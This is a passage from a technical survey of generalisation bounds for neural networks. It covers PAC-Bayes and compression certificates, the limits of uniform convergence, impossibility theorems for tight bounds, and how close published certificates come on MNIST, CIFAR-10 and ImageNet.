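If the central network beats the random ones by 6.7 points on both training data and new data, the middle term is zero and derandomisation does not loosen the bound. This is hard to guarantee without seeing the new data. The guarantee covers every central network with weights up to a given size. It depends on how steeply the network's outputs change, and how sharply they curve, as the weights move.

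They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and compared their bound with an earlier one by Biggs and Guedj, which relies on margins (how far the correct class's score exceeds the next best). At the true sample size both bounds equalled 1, so neither gave a usable certificate. To compare trends anyway, they evaluated the formulas as if there were 100 billion training examples when varying the width of the hidden layer, and 6 billion when varying the batch size (the number of examples per training step). They also replaced worst cases in their own bound with the largest values seen during training, which makes that bound look tighter than it is. The table gives the fitted exponents, where an exponent of 0.3 for width means that the quantity grows like the width to the power 0.3.

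| Quantity | Width, learning rate 0.01 | Width, learning rate 0.05 | Batch size, learning rate 0.01 | Batch size, learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin bound | 0.759 | 0.457 | −0.136 | −0.237 |
| Smoothness-based bound | 0.274 | 0.378 | 0.078 | −0.152 |
| Test error | −0.045 | −0.107 | −0.026 | −0.024 |

At the lower learning rate, doubling the width multiplies the margin bound by about 1.7 and the newer, smoothness-based bound by 1.2, while the test error falls by about 3%. Both bounds therefore get looser as networks get wider. Derandomisation is not the main cause. With the noise level held fixed, the derandomisation term had an exponent of 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the rest of the bound. The test error hardly changed with batch size, but at the lower learning rate the two bounds moved in opposite directions. These are fits to one small type of network, averaged over three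 runs, so the signs of the effects are more informative than their exact sizes.

### Choosing after seeing the data

Developers usually train more than once, and some of their choices don't loosen the bound. A compression bound already covers every network in the code, and a PAC-Bayes bound covers every posterior, so developers can try a thousand training recipes and keep the network with the lowest certificate, provided that the code or the prior stays fixed. Choosing among several codes, priors or forms of bound requires a correction that makes the bound looser.

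The 2022 paper by Lotfi and colleagues accounts for such choices by including them in the description. Picking one of H values listed in advance adds log₂ H bits. In the running example, choosing among ten learning rates, eight levels of rounding and a million subspace dimensions would add about 26 bits in total and raise the certificate by about 0.04 points.

The usual list of preset values for a parameter inside the bound, such as Catoni's β, may not include the best value. *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses* (Casado, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) instead optimises the parameter exactly, which adds a ln n term. That would be 11 nats for 60,000 examples, again a tiny fraction of 1,389.

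García-Pérez and colleagues show in their experiments how much the free choices can matter. They compute every certificate from the same binary-KL bound at 97.5% confidence and vary only the training objective. The usual method is to differentiate one of the closed forms. They also differentiate the equation kl(q, p) = K directly, which gives the exact rates at which the certificate changes with the training loss and the divergence. In the running example, one point of training error affects the certificate as much as about 1,100 bits of description. A loose closed form gets this ratio wrong, so training settles on the wrong compromise between the two.

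| Training objective | Trained on cross-entropy | Adjusted to target error rate | With tuned divergence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic form | 0.425 | 0.345 | 0.315 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.315 |
| Exact binary KL | 0.356 | 0.325 | 0.315 |

The figures are certified bounds on the MNIST error rate. In the first column, the exact objective gives a worse certificate than a looser one because it optimised a bound on cross-entropy, while the certificate is for classification error. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form happens to penalise divergence too lightly, which compensated for this mismatch. Once the weight on the divergence was also tuned, the three objectives tied. This suggests that most of the improvement came from finding a better posterior, and that one well-chosen weight can replace the better formula. The paper also reports trying several scales for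 the prior and mentions no union bound, but the correction would be negligible next to a divergence of more than 6,000 nats.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the certificate for a four-layer network with 9,946 parameters fell from 0.841 with the quadratic objective to 0.738 with the exact one. For a five-layer network, only the exact objective gave a certificate below 0.9, the error of random guessing. With larger networks, every objective left the posterior at the prior, because moving away from it increased the complexity term by more than the reduction in training error could offset. Lotfi and colleagues had already certified an error of 58.2% in 2022, also with a prior that used no data, so the paper's claim to give the first non-vacuous CIFAR-10 bounds for neural networks is wrong as stated. Their network had a larger complexity term, roughly 0.14 nats per example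 against 0.05, but its certificate implies a training error of about a third, compared with 0.587 for the four-layer network from 2025.

### Attributing the slack

An author can divide up the slack by removing one part of the bound at a time and recomputing. For the running example, in per cent:

| Step | Value after the step | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root certificate | 12.76 | |
| Switch to binary KL | 6.59 | −6.17 |
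| Set the description length to zero | 2.14 | −4.45 |
| Remove the confidence term | 2.00 | −0.14 |
| Move from training error to test error | 2.50 | +0.50 |

Only the first two values are valid certificates, and the others are diagnostics. The last step is the real generalisation gap, which partly hides the slack. The order of the steps strongly affects how much looseness each one appears to cause. Removing the description while still using the square-root form lowers the certificate from 12.76 to 2.50, so the description appears to cause nearly all the looseness. It is safer to fix the inequality first, since that improvement has no drawback, and then measure how much looseness the description adds.

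To measure how much of the gap comes from using random weights, an author needs the test error of both the randomised classifier and the fixed network. In the García-Pérez run above, the certificate was 33.5% and the central network's test error was 9.6%, a gap of 23.9 points. Random weights account for 6.7 points, and the step from training loss to certificate accounts for 16.1. The remaining 1.1 points are the difference between the randomised classifier's test error and the training loss used in the bound, which includes an allowance for sampling.

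More data shrinks every part of the bound that depends on K, provided the description does not grow along with the data. With ten times as many examples and the same description and error rates, the running example's square-root certificate would fall from 12.8% to 5.4% and its binary-KL certificate from 6.6% to 3.1%. The smoothness-based derandomisation term also vanishes as the sample grows, but a margin-based method by Banerjee and colleagues leaves a residual that does not. The accuracy lost to compression also remains, unless the developers use some of the gain from the new data to allow a longer description. The factor of two for majority votes does not shrink either. If the random classifier has an error rate of 16.3%, a bound with this factor cannot certify an error rate below 32.6% for the vote, however many examples there are.

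## Bounds from norms and uniform convergence, and proofs that some cannot be tight

Unlike compression and PAC-Bayes bounds, a uniform-convergence bound gives one allowance to a whole set of networks. It is a number ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

|population loss − training loss| ≤ ε, for every network in the set at once

The union bound over M equally weighted candidates is the simplest uniform convergence bound. Networks with continuous weights form an infinite set, so theorists replace the count M with a measure of the set's capacity.

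### Parameter counts and weight norms

The classical measure of capacity for two-class problems is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) states that if the VC dimension is d, the squared difference between training error and population error is on average at most a constant times (d + 1)/n. Training error is therefore a good guide to population error when n is much larger than d, but the guarantee is empty when d is larger than n.

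The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its size. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) cites a bound of order Lw/√n for a network with L layers of w units each. For five layers of 1,024 units and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the bound is about 21, or 2,100%, ignoring constants. Lowering it to 5% would take about ten billion images.

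Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that large networks can fit randomly labelled data perfectly, and many researchers concluded that conventional learning theory was useless for deep networks. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds* (2020) concludes more narrowly that the evidence points to a need for complexity measures that depend on the data distribution, because it concerned fixed sets of functions, such as all those a network can compute, or all those that training could reach on some dataset, however unlikely that dataset is.

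The main response was to measure the size of the trained weights instead of counting them. A bound by Neyshabur and colleagues from 2018 adds two terms. The first is the fraction of training examples on which the correct class's score beats the next best by less than a chosen margin γ. The second, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

(B L √w / (γ √n)) × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × √( Σ ‖W_k − Z_k‖_F² / ‖W_k‖² )

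Here B is the length of the longest input, W_k holds the weights of layer k, and Z_k holds their random starting values. The spectral norm ‖W_k‖ is the largest factor by which layer k can lengthen a vector, so the product limits how much the whole network can magnify a small change. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries, so the last factor measures how far training moved the weights. The bound is small when the weights stay close to their starting values, the network magnifies changes little, and it separates the classes by a wide margin.

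These bounds are very large in practice. On MNIST, Nagarajan and Kolter plot values between roughly 10,000 and 300,000 for this bound and a similar one by Bartlett and colleagues. Most of the size comes from the product of spectral norms, which ranges from on the order of 100 to 10,000 in the same networks. Another norm-based bound came to 12,557 on a small CIFAR task.

### Bounds that rise as the test error falls

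A loose bound could still be useful if it moved in the right direction, so Nagarajan and Kolter tested how these bounds change with the amount of data. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST subsets of between 128 and 32,768 images, updating the weights after every single image. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one when the network classified 99% of its training images with a margin of at least 10. They then fitted power laws in the number of training images n:

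| Quantity | Growth with n |
|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least n^0.4 |
| Product of spectral norms | about n |
| Norm-based bounds | at least n^0.68 |

As n increases 256-fold across the whole range, the test error falls to about a tenth of its starting value, while the bounds rise more than 40-fold. If the product of five spectral norms grows like n, each norm grows like n^0.2, so the last factor in the formula grows like n^0.4/n^0.2 = n^0.2. Multiplying this by n for the product of norms and by the formula's 1/√n gives n^0.7, close to the measured rate. The 1/√n factor shrinks too slowly to cancel the growth of the weights.

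The older parameter-counting bound is also vacuous, but it falls as 1/√n. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore argue that norm-based bounds replaced one source of looseness with another that is unrelated to parameter counts. Choosing a larger margin γ did not stop the bounds from growing with n. Measuring distance from a better centre than the starting weights would not help either, because two networks trained from the same starting point on separate samples also ended up further apart as n grew. Larger batches improved the behaviour, so the bounds rise in some training settings but not all.

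### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot cover

A natural fix is to restrict the set of classifiers to networks that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter discard a collection of training sets with total probability at most δ and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm produces from the remaining training sets. The tightest possible uniform-convergence bound is then the largest gap between population loss and training loss over all pairs of a remaining classifier and a remaining training set. In their example, this bound is nearly vacuous even though every remaining classifier has low test error.

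The example is a linear classifier trained on inputs labelled +1 or −1. A few coordinates of each input carry the signal, which is 2yu for label y and a fixed vector u of length 1/√n. The other D coordinates hold Gaussian noise with variance 32/D each. Training takes one gradient step from zero weights. The resulting weights are 2nu on the signal coordinates and, on the noise coordinates, the sum of the n training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The classifier predicts the sign of its score, the weighted sum of the coordinates.

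For a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score in the correct direction, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). With 1,000 training examples and about a million noise coordinates, that standard deviation is 1. The classifier therefore makes a mistake only when the noise is more than four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in 100,000. For a training input, the noise adds a further 32 in the correct direction, because the weights contain that input's own noise vector, so the classifier gets the training set right by a wide margin.

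Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, while keeping the labels and the signal, changes each score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. The reversed sample is as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform-convergence bound may exclude a collection of unlikely samples with total probability at most δ, which the theorem takes to be a quarter or less. A random sample and its reversed copy each fall into this collection with probability at most δ, so some sample remains together with its reversed copy. The classifier trained on that sample has a population error of at most a tiny ε and an error of 100% on the reversed copy, so the uniform-convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

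The same effect appeared in an ordinary neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to identify which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. The number of training points, n, ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000, and the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were about 60,000, although the moved set has the same distribution as a fresh sample. Pictures show that the decision boundary bulges around individual training points and runs between the spheres elsewhere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale and complicated close to the training data.

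Both failures involve a classifier that does badly on a sample and well on the population. A certificate only has to rule out the opposite case, where a classifier does well on the sample and badly on the population, so the theorem does not cover a truly one-sided bound. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but add that PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, are also nearly vacuous in their examples. The theorem also concerns constructed problems. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) go further than the proof when they claim, in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, that it proves any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning.

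### Replacing the classifier with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the failure and argue that uniform convergence is still useful if it covers a different predictor. They choose a surrogate that behaves like the trained classifier but depends less on the details of the sample. On average over training samples, the generalisation gap of the trained classifier is then the sum of three differences:

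- the trained classifier's population loss minus the surrogate's
- the surrogate's own generalisation gap
- the surrogate's training loss minus the trained classifier's

Uniform convergence only has to limit the surrogate's gap. Direct calculation handles the other two differences.

Their main example has inputs of 40 random bits (the theorem allows any even number). The learner labels an input correctly unless that input is missing from the training set and its mirror image, with every bit flipped, is present. With 60,000 training examples, the population error is at most 60,000/2^40, or about five in 100 million. But the learner gets almost every example wrong on the mirrored training set, which is as probable as the original, so the uniform-convergence bound is above 99.8%.

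Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by erasing the first k bits of every training example, redrawing them at random and applying the same learner, averaging over the redraws. They call this derandomisation because it removes part of the dependence on the random sample, although the surrogate is a randomised classifier. Erasing more bits makes it harder to find a sample on which the surrogate fails. Their bound on the average gap of the original learner is about 43% for k = 20, 2.4% for k = 24 and 0.03% for k = 30.

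The argument depends mostly on the choice of surrogate. A surrogate that retains all the information in the sample is the original classifier, and one that retains none gives a bound that restates the quantity being bounded. Only a surrogate between the two is informative, and finding one requires knowledge of the problem. The bound above assumes that the inputs are uniformly random bits, and it limits an average over training samples. It explains why this learner generalises, but developers could not compute it as a certificate from data alone.

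### Bounds over the region that training visits

More recent work keeps the trained weights and shrinks the set in another way. An optimiser moves through a thin path in the space of weights, and the path depends on the sample. The bounds that Leroux and colleagues survey limit the largest gap along that path, measured on the same sample that produced it. They share a template, in which the gap is at most about

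√( (complexity of the path + dependence of the path on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument pairs a classifier trained on one sample with a different sample. These bounds never make that comparison, but avoiding it adds the second term under the root.

The complexity term measures how spread out the path is. Early versions count the balls of a given radius needed to cover it, or estimate its fractal dimension, which is the rate at which that count grows as the balls shrink. A later version connects the points of the path by the shortest tree and adds up the edge lengths, each raised to a power. Another, positive magnitude, estimates the effective number of distinct points at a given scale. With the last two measures, a path that stays in a few clusters gets a low value even if it contains thousands of steps.

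The dependence term is harder to compute. It is a form of mutual information, the logarithm of the largest factor by which knowing the sample can raise the probability of a set of paths. Leroux and colleagues call it essentially intractable for the optimisers used in practice. It can also be infinite, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, where the weights are an exact function of continuous data. A PAC-Bayes posterior concentrated on one point has infinite divergence from its prior for the same reason.

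In 2026 Tuci and colleagues replaced this term with a stability assumption that changing J training examples changes the loss at matching points of the path by at most βJ. Their bounds contain the cube root of β, which shrinks slowly as β falls. With a million training examples, β as small as one in a million and losses between 0 and 1, the tree-based bound is at least four percentage points before accounting for the path's complexity. The bound also applies only to an average over training samples, and retraining a large network a few times cannot verify β. These results relate generalisation to the shape of the training path, but they have not yet produced a certificate.

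### When the sample does not determine the loss

Nagarajan and Kolter ruled out one method of proof in particular examples, and in 2023 Gastpar and colleagues set out to find limits that apply to every method. They started from a study by Jiang and colleagues, who examined more than a dozen published bounds and found none that was tight for all the networks they trained.

A loss is estimable to accuracy ε if some formula, given the training sample and the trained model, estimates the population loss to within ε with high probability for every data distribution. A uniformly tight bound is such a formula, so if no formula can estimate the loss, no bound can be uniformly tight, whatever complexity term it uses. Conversely, adding ε to an accurate estimate gives a tight upper bound.

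Feldman and colleagues give an example of a quantity that no formula can estimate accurately. Restated for classifiers, it involves 1,025 candidates, one of which is always right while the other 1,024 guess at random. The developers do not know which one is good, so they pick the first candidate that makes no mistakes on ten training examples. Each guesser gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, and in about 37% of samples exactly one guesser does. Two candidates then have perfect records, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The chosen classifier's population error is either 0% or 50%, and nothing in the sample distinguishes the two cases. Any estimate computed from the sample is therefore wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. The union bound gives 70% here. A better inequality could lower that figure but could not make it tight.

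Gastpar and colleagues prove a general version for the overparameterised setting. They call a setting overparameterised if the sample is too small for any learning algorithm to succeed on all the distributions under consideration, whatever the number of parameters. In one of their arguments, they suppose that a bound is always low for the correct function. An algorithm could then search all the functions that fit the training sample and return the one with the lowest bound. The returned function would have low population loss on every distribution, which the definition rules out. So on some distribution the bound must be high for the correct function, even though its population loss is zero.

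The quantitative theorem concerns a set of functions with VC dimension d and a sample of at most d/2 examples. The examples come from d inputs that the set can label in every way, and the true labelling is chosen at random. In the first scenario, the algorithm always returns one fixed function, which happens to be the true one, so the loss is 0. In the second, the algorithm returns a random function that fits the sample. This function is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, and at least half of the inputs are unseen, so the loss is about 25% or more. The sample and the returned function look exactly alike in the two scenarios, so a formula that uses only those must give the same estimate of the loss in both. In at least one scenario, that estimate is off by about 12.5 percentage points or more at least roughly half the time.

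With a dataset of 60,000 photographs and 30,000 of them used for training, the theorem applies as long as nothing is known about how photographs relate to labels. In practice much is known, since similar photographs usually have the same label. Gastpar and colleagues call the extent to which their results apply to existing bounds "a matter of some debate", but they count VC, spectral-norm, and several PAC-Bayes and compression bounds among those affected when applied to large networks. The theorem does not show that any of these bounds is loose for a particular network on particular data.

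### Learning well and knowing it

The two-scenario argument applies only when the formula doesn't use information about which algorithm produced the function. If the algorithm is known to always return the same function, the training loss is an excellent estimate of the population loss. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also consider formulas that receive a complete description of the algorithm, and for these they prove a trade-off between learning and estimating.

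Suppose that the algorithm favours some functions and learns them well from n examples, but that samples from other possible functions often look the same as samples from the favoured ones. When one of these other functions produces such a sample, the algorithm returns a favoured function, because it fits the data, and the loss is high. The formula uses only the data and the algorithm, so it gives the same estimate whichever function produced the sample. If no algorithm can get below a 50% loss across all the functions, and this one reaches 2% on the favoured functions, the theorem implies that every formula is wrong by more than (50 − 2)/2 = 24 points with a probability that depends on how far the samples overlap. This minimum error is larger when the algorithm does better on the favoured functions.

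Parity functions illustrate the trade-off. A parity function picks out some of the input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned parity function has an error of either 0% or 50%. Suppose the inputs have three bits and there are two training examples, 100 with label 1 and 010 with label 0. The first example shows that the first bit counts, and the second shows that the second bit does not, but neither shows whether the third bit counts. An algorithm biased towards ignoring the third bit returns "the first bit", which is either perfect or no better than guessing. Another example with a 1 in the third place would show whether the third bit counts.

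Gastpar and colleagues extend this to every algorithm with a linear bias, meaning one that prefers a fixed subspace of the parity functions, as the example prefers functions without the third bit. For deterministic algorithms with at least six training examples and no more examples than bits, every formula is off by at least 25 percentage points on some parity function more than 32% of the time. With 11 labels instead of two, the error is either 0% or 91%, and every formula can be off by 45 percentage points more than 40% of the time, so choosing between 0% and 91% by coin flip would do almost as well.

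Gastpar and colleagues point out that neural networks can represent every parity function, and that some architectures provably learn a suitable subset of them by gradient descent. The trade-off therefore applies to at least some neural networks, though critics can object that nobody trains networks on parity functions to solve practical problems. Whether the trade-off applies to an image classifier depends on whether there are plausible labellings of the world that would produce the same training data but give the classifier a much higher loss.

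### The average over a family of distributions

The 2023 trade-off gives no simple description of the algorithms it affects. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, fix a family of distributions, draw one at random and then draw a sample from it. An algorithm is estimable on average if some formula comes within ε of its loss with high probability over both draws. This is easier to satisfy than a guarantee for every distribution, so proving that an algorithm cannot satisfy it is a stronger result.

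They describe an algorithm's preference with a set F of favoured functions. The algorithm interpolates F if it returns a member of F whenever some member fits the sample. They prove two lower bounds for such algorithms:

- If a set of functions has a large VC dimension d and the sample has at most √d/10 examples, the set contains an F for which every formula misses by at least 25 points with probability at least 1/6, on a suitable family of distributions.
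- If F consists of about 2^n functions that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that any two of them agree on close to half of all inputs, every formula misses by close to 25 points or more with probability at least 0.16.

The first result needs a very large class, with d at least 360 billion for a sample of 60,000 examples. The theorem for formulas that do not take the algorithm into account needs a d of only 120,000. The 2025 paper leaves open what happens for sample sizes between √d and d.

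The positive result is that a tight bound exists for stable algorithms, meaning those whose loss barely changes when a block of k training examples is removed. Feldman and colleagues describe an estimator that trains on the other n − k examples and measures the loss on the k left out. Since the loss barely changes, that measurement also applies to the model trained on all n examples. The tight bound in this case is therefore a held-out estimate, computed with a second training run.

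Gastpar and colleagues end with a condition that *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lp Correlation Vα* (2026) summarises as follows: a tight bound exists if and only if the variance of the population loss, given the sample, is small. Several distributions may be consistent with the sample, and the algorithm's loss may differ between them. If it hardly differs, the average loss over those distributions is a good estimate. In the three-bit parity example, the loss is 0% or 50% with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 25 points and the best estimate, 25%, is always wrong by 25 points. The condition is exact, but it nearly restates the problem, and checking it requires a description of the family of distributions.

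### What the theorems leave possible

These results still allow a bound to be tight for one network on one dataset, and the MNIST certificate listed by Picard-Weibel and colleagues came within about half a point of the test score. To be uniformly tight, the same formula would also have to come close on every other problem, including those where its prior is badly suited to the data.

Gastpar and colleagues see two ways to get bounds that are tight throughout their stated range. One is to specify the "natural" distributions for which the bound is tight, and the other is to assume something about the algorithm that rules out the kind of learning in the trade-off theorem. They recommend that every new bound for the overparameterised setting include one or the other, and they prefer bounds that address a specific combination of algorithm and distribution.

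In linear regression, assumptions about the data can make a bound tight in the limit. Negrea and colleagues study the case with more input features than training examples, where the smallest weights that fit the data also fit the random noise in the labels. They prove that no set containing the learned predictor with probability above two-thirds has a uniform bound that shrinks to zero. They then assume Gaussian inputs whose variance is spread over features in a way that Bartlett and colleagues call benign, and use the predictor that noise-free labels would produce as a surrogate. Under these assumptions, the bound on the expected loss converges to the variance of the label noise, which is the lowest loss any predictor can have. The bound contains unspecified constants and the true coefficients, so it is not a certificate.

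An assumption about the algorithm can also help when the training loss is useless. Feldman and colleagues consider an algorithm that trains a simple base classifier and then memorises every training example the classifier got wrong. Its training error is always zero, and its population error is the probability that a new input is not in the training set and the base classifier gets it wrong. They estimate this as the fraction of training examples that the base classifier got wrong and that occur only once. If the base classifier makes 2,000 mistakes on 50,000 examples, and 1,900 of the misclassified examples have no duplicate, the estimate is 3.8%. If the base classifier comes from a set with VC dimension d, the mean squared error of this estimate is of order (d/n) ln(n/d), for any data distribution and any labelling. The guarantee is informative only if d is small compared with n, so it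 does not cover a base classifier that is itself a large neural network.

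## How close bounds come for image and text classifiers

The limits in the previous section apply to a formula that has to be tight everywhere, so researchers can still look for a tight bound on one network and one dataset. Since 2017 they have found several ways to get non-vacuous bounds for neural networks. Most of these methods certify a randomised or compressed version of the network, or a simpler network with similar predictions, rather than the network a developer would deploy.

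### Widening a trained network into a distribution

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They used a two-class version of MNIST, in which the digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, with 55,000 training images. After training a network in the ordinary way until it made almost no training mistakes, they took four steps:

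1. They chose a normal prior centred on the network's random starting weights, with one variance for all the weights. They picked that variance from a preset list and paid for the choice with a union bound.
2. They put a normal distribution around the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight.
3. They adjusted the centres and variances by gradient descent, for 200,000 steps, to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound.
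4. They drew 150,000 networks from the result to estimate its average training error, then computed the certificate with the binary-KL form.

The third step widens the distribution wherever the weights can move without causing many training mistakes, which lowers its divergence from the prior. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the training error rose from 0.1% to 2.8% when the weights were sampled from this distribution, and the divergence ended at 5,144 nats, or about 0.09 per training image. The certified bound on test error was 16.1% at 96.5% confidence, which is 4.7 times the random network's measured test error of 3.4%. The bound does not cover the original network, which had a test error of 1.8%.

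The certified bounds on test error for six networks ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, compared with roughly 3% for a bound computed from held-out data. The certified bounds grew slowly with network size. The largest network had five times as many weights as the network described above, and the best known upper limit on its VC dimension was seven times as high, at 187 million, but its certified bound was only 1.4 times as high.

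Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels, which it memorised almost perfectly. No classifier can beat 50% error on new random labels, so a valid method could not give a useful bound here. The divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous. Because the method gives a useful bound for the network trained on true labels but not for the one trained on random labels, it reflects something real about the data, even though its 16% bound is a poor estimate of the 3% test error on true labels.

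### Shorter files

In 2019 Zhou and colleagues got the first non-vacuous generalisation bounds at ImageNet scale by compressing trained networks with off-the-shelf methods. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an error bound only has to be below 99.9% to beat random guessing.

The MNIST experiments of Lotfi and colleagues in 2022 show why off-the-shelf compression gives loose bounds. Their certified bound on test error was 47.9% with standard pruning and 11.6% with a small random subspace. Working backwards from the file sizes gives a training error of about 1% for the pruned network and about 4% for the subspace network. But the subspace network's file is 17 times smaller, and with 60,000 training images this lowers the bound by much more than the extra training error raises it.

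These bounds use no data to build the code, so every training image can be used to compute the certificate. However, the compressed networks they cover are less accurate than ordinarily trained ones. The CIFAR-10 certificate of 58.2% is less than twice the training error of the network it covers, but ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gives error rates of around 6%, so no one would deploy the compressed network instead.

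### Learning the prior from part of the data

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues moved most of the learning into the prior. They split the training data, trained an ordinary network on one part, and centred a narrow normal prior on that network. They then trained the posterior to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound and computed the certificate on the remaining examples. The theorem allows this because the prior does not depend on those examples.

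The 1.55% MNIST certificate that Picard-Weibel and colleagues list uses a data-dependent prior. Lotfi and colleagues also used one for their 40.9% ImageNet certificate for the MobileViT network.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, reran the recipe with the 2021 code at 99% confidence:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data used for the prior | 20% | 60% or 70% |
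| Divergence of posterior from prior (nats) | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Test error of the random network | 0.82% | 11.3% |
| Certificate | 2.28% | 14.0% |

The divergence is about a thousandth of the 5,144 nats in the 2017 experiment, which means the posterior has barely moved from the prior. Nearly all the learning happened before the PAC-Bayes step, and the remaining data mostly served to check the result. The certificate therefore resembles a test-set bound, though a test-set bound is usually lower.

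Most of the MNIST slack in this rerun arises because Bazinet and colleagues estimated the random network's training error from only 2,000 sampled networks. If the training error is close to the test error, the allowance for so few draws accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.5 points of slack. With the 150,000 draws that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used, the certificate would be roughly 1.2%.

### A guarantee for the network itself

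In their defence of uniform convergence, Negrea and colleagues bounded a trained classifier through a surrogate, but they needed to know the data distribution to work out how the two differed. Bazinet and colleagues measure the difference instead. Let f be the target, which is the network the developers want to deploy, and let h be a surrogate simple enough to have a good certificate. If f mislabels an input, then either h mislabels it too or the two predictions differ. Therefore

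population error of f ≤ population error of h + probability that f and h disagree

Any theorem for h can bound the first term. The second depends only on predictions, so developers can estimate it on unlabelled inputs. They count how often f and h disagree on m fresh inputs and apply the binomial-tail bound, treating each disagreement as a mistake. The combined bound fails with probability at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities. The argument holds however f was built or trained, provided the unlabelled inputs played no part in training f or choosing h.

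For example, one MNIST surrogate was a compressed network with a certificate of 2.45%. The target, a convolutional network with a test error of 0.50%, had a certificate of 3.45%, so disagreement between the two networks added one percentage point. With 10,800 unlabelled images, that corresponds to different predictions on about 0.7% of them. Experiments with smaller sets suggest that one to two thousand unlabelled images are enough, and that with fewer than a thousand the bound varies a lot from draw to draw.

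The same method on CIFAR-10 gave a much looser result. The target was a ResNet18, a standard image network, with a test error of 5.84%, and the certificate was 35.06%. The 29.2 points of slack divide as follows:

| Source of slack | Points |
|---|---|
| Surrogate's certificate (20.15%) minus its test error (14.95%) | 5.2 |
| Surrogate's test error minus the target's | 9.1 |
| Allowance for disagreement | 14.9 |

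The inequality counts every disagreement as an error by the target, even when the target is right and the surrogate is wrong. Most of the disagreements here must be of this type, because the target is much more accurate. If the surrogate's error is s and the target's is a smaller e, the two must disagree on at least s − e of inputs, so the bound can never fall below 2s − e. For this pair that minimum is about 24%, four times the target's error, and collecting more data would not lower it. The bound can be tight only if the surrogate is nearly as accurate as the target.

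### Surrogates described by their training examples

Some surrogates have a different kind of guarantee, the sample-compression bound. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, depends only on the few training examples nearest the boundary, so retraining on those alone gives the same classifier. Listing those k of the n training examples is therefore enough to describe the model, and the other n − k act as a test set.

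The developers chose those k examples after seeing the data, so they have to pay for the choice. The bound divides δ among all the possible lists, giving each list of length k the share

δ × 6 / (π² (k + 1)²) ÷ (number of ways to choose k examples from n)

and then applies the binomial-tail bound to the mistakes on the remaining examples. This is the compression bound again, with a list of examples in place of a file. Suppose n is 43,200, which is the number of labelled MNIST images in these experiments, and k is 432. There are so many lists that naming one takes about 3,500 bits, or eight bits per listed example. Even if the model made no mistakes on the other 42,768 images, its certificate at 99% confidence would be 5.5%. If the developers had drawn the 432 examples at random, there would be nothing to pay for and the certificate would be about 0.01%.

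Bazinet and colleagues compared both kinds of list with compressed and random surrogates. Coreset methods select a small, informative subset of the training data. Pick-To-Learn builds its list during training and has its own bound. The certificates below are for the unmodified targets, which had test errors of 0.50% and 5.84%.

| Surrogate | MNIST certificate | Ratio | CIFAR-10 certificate | Ratio |
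|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 3.6 | 17.36% | 3.0 |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 6.9 | 35.06% | 6.0 |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 7.8 | 57.13% | 9.8 |
| Random network with learned prior | 4.83% | 9.7 | 28.13% | 4.8 |
| Best selected coreset | 21.50% | 43 | 81.72% | 14 |

The random subset gives the best bound on both datasets. It is also the simplest method, as it amounts to training a second network on part of the data and testing it on the rest. Selecting examples more carefully loosens the bound by more than it improves accuracy. The compressed surrogates are similar in practice. They start from a network trained on 20% or 50% of the labelled data, and the part that counts towards the bound's complexity term is only 30 to 40 bytes long. On CIFAR-10 this part improved the pretrained network little, if at all.

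The paper's certificates for random subsets are for the surrogates with the tightest bounds from a search over training settings. A test-set bound needs a correction for that search, but the paper mentions none. The correction would probably add less than half a percentage point to the bounds.

A recent norm-based bound gave a value of about 300 million per cent for the same MNIST network and a 22-digit value for the ResNet18.

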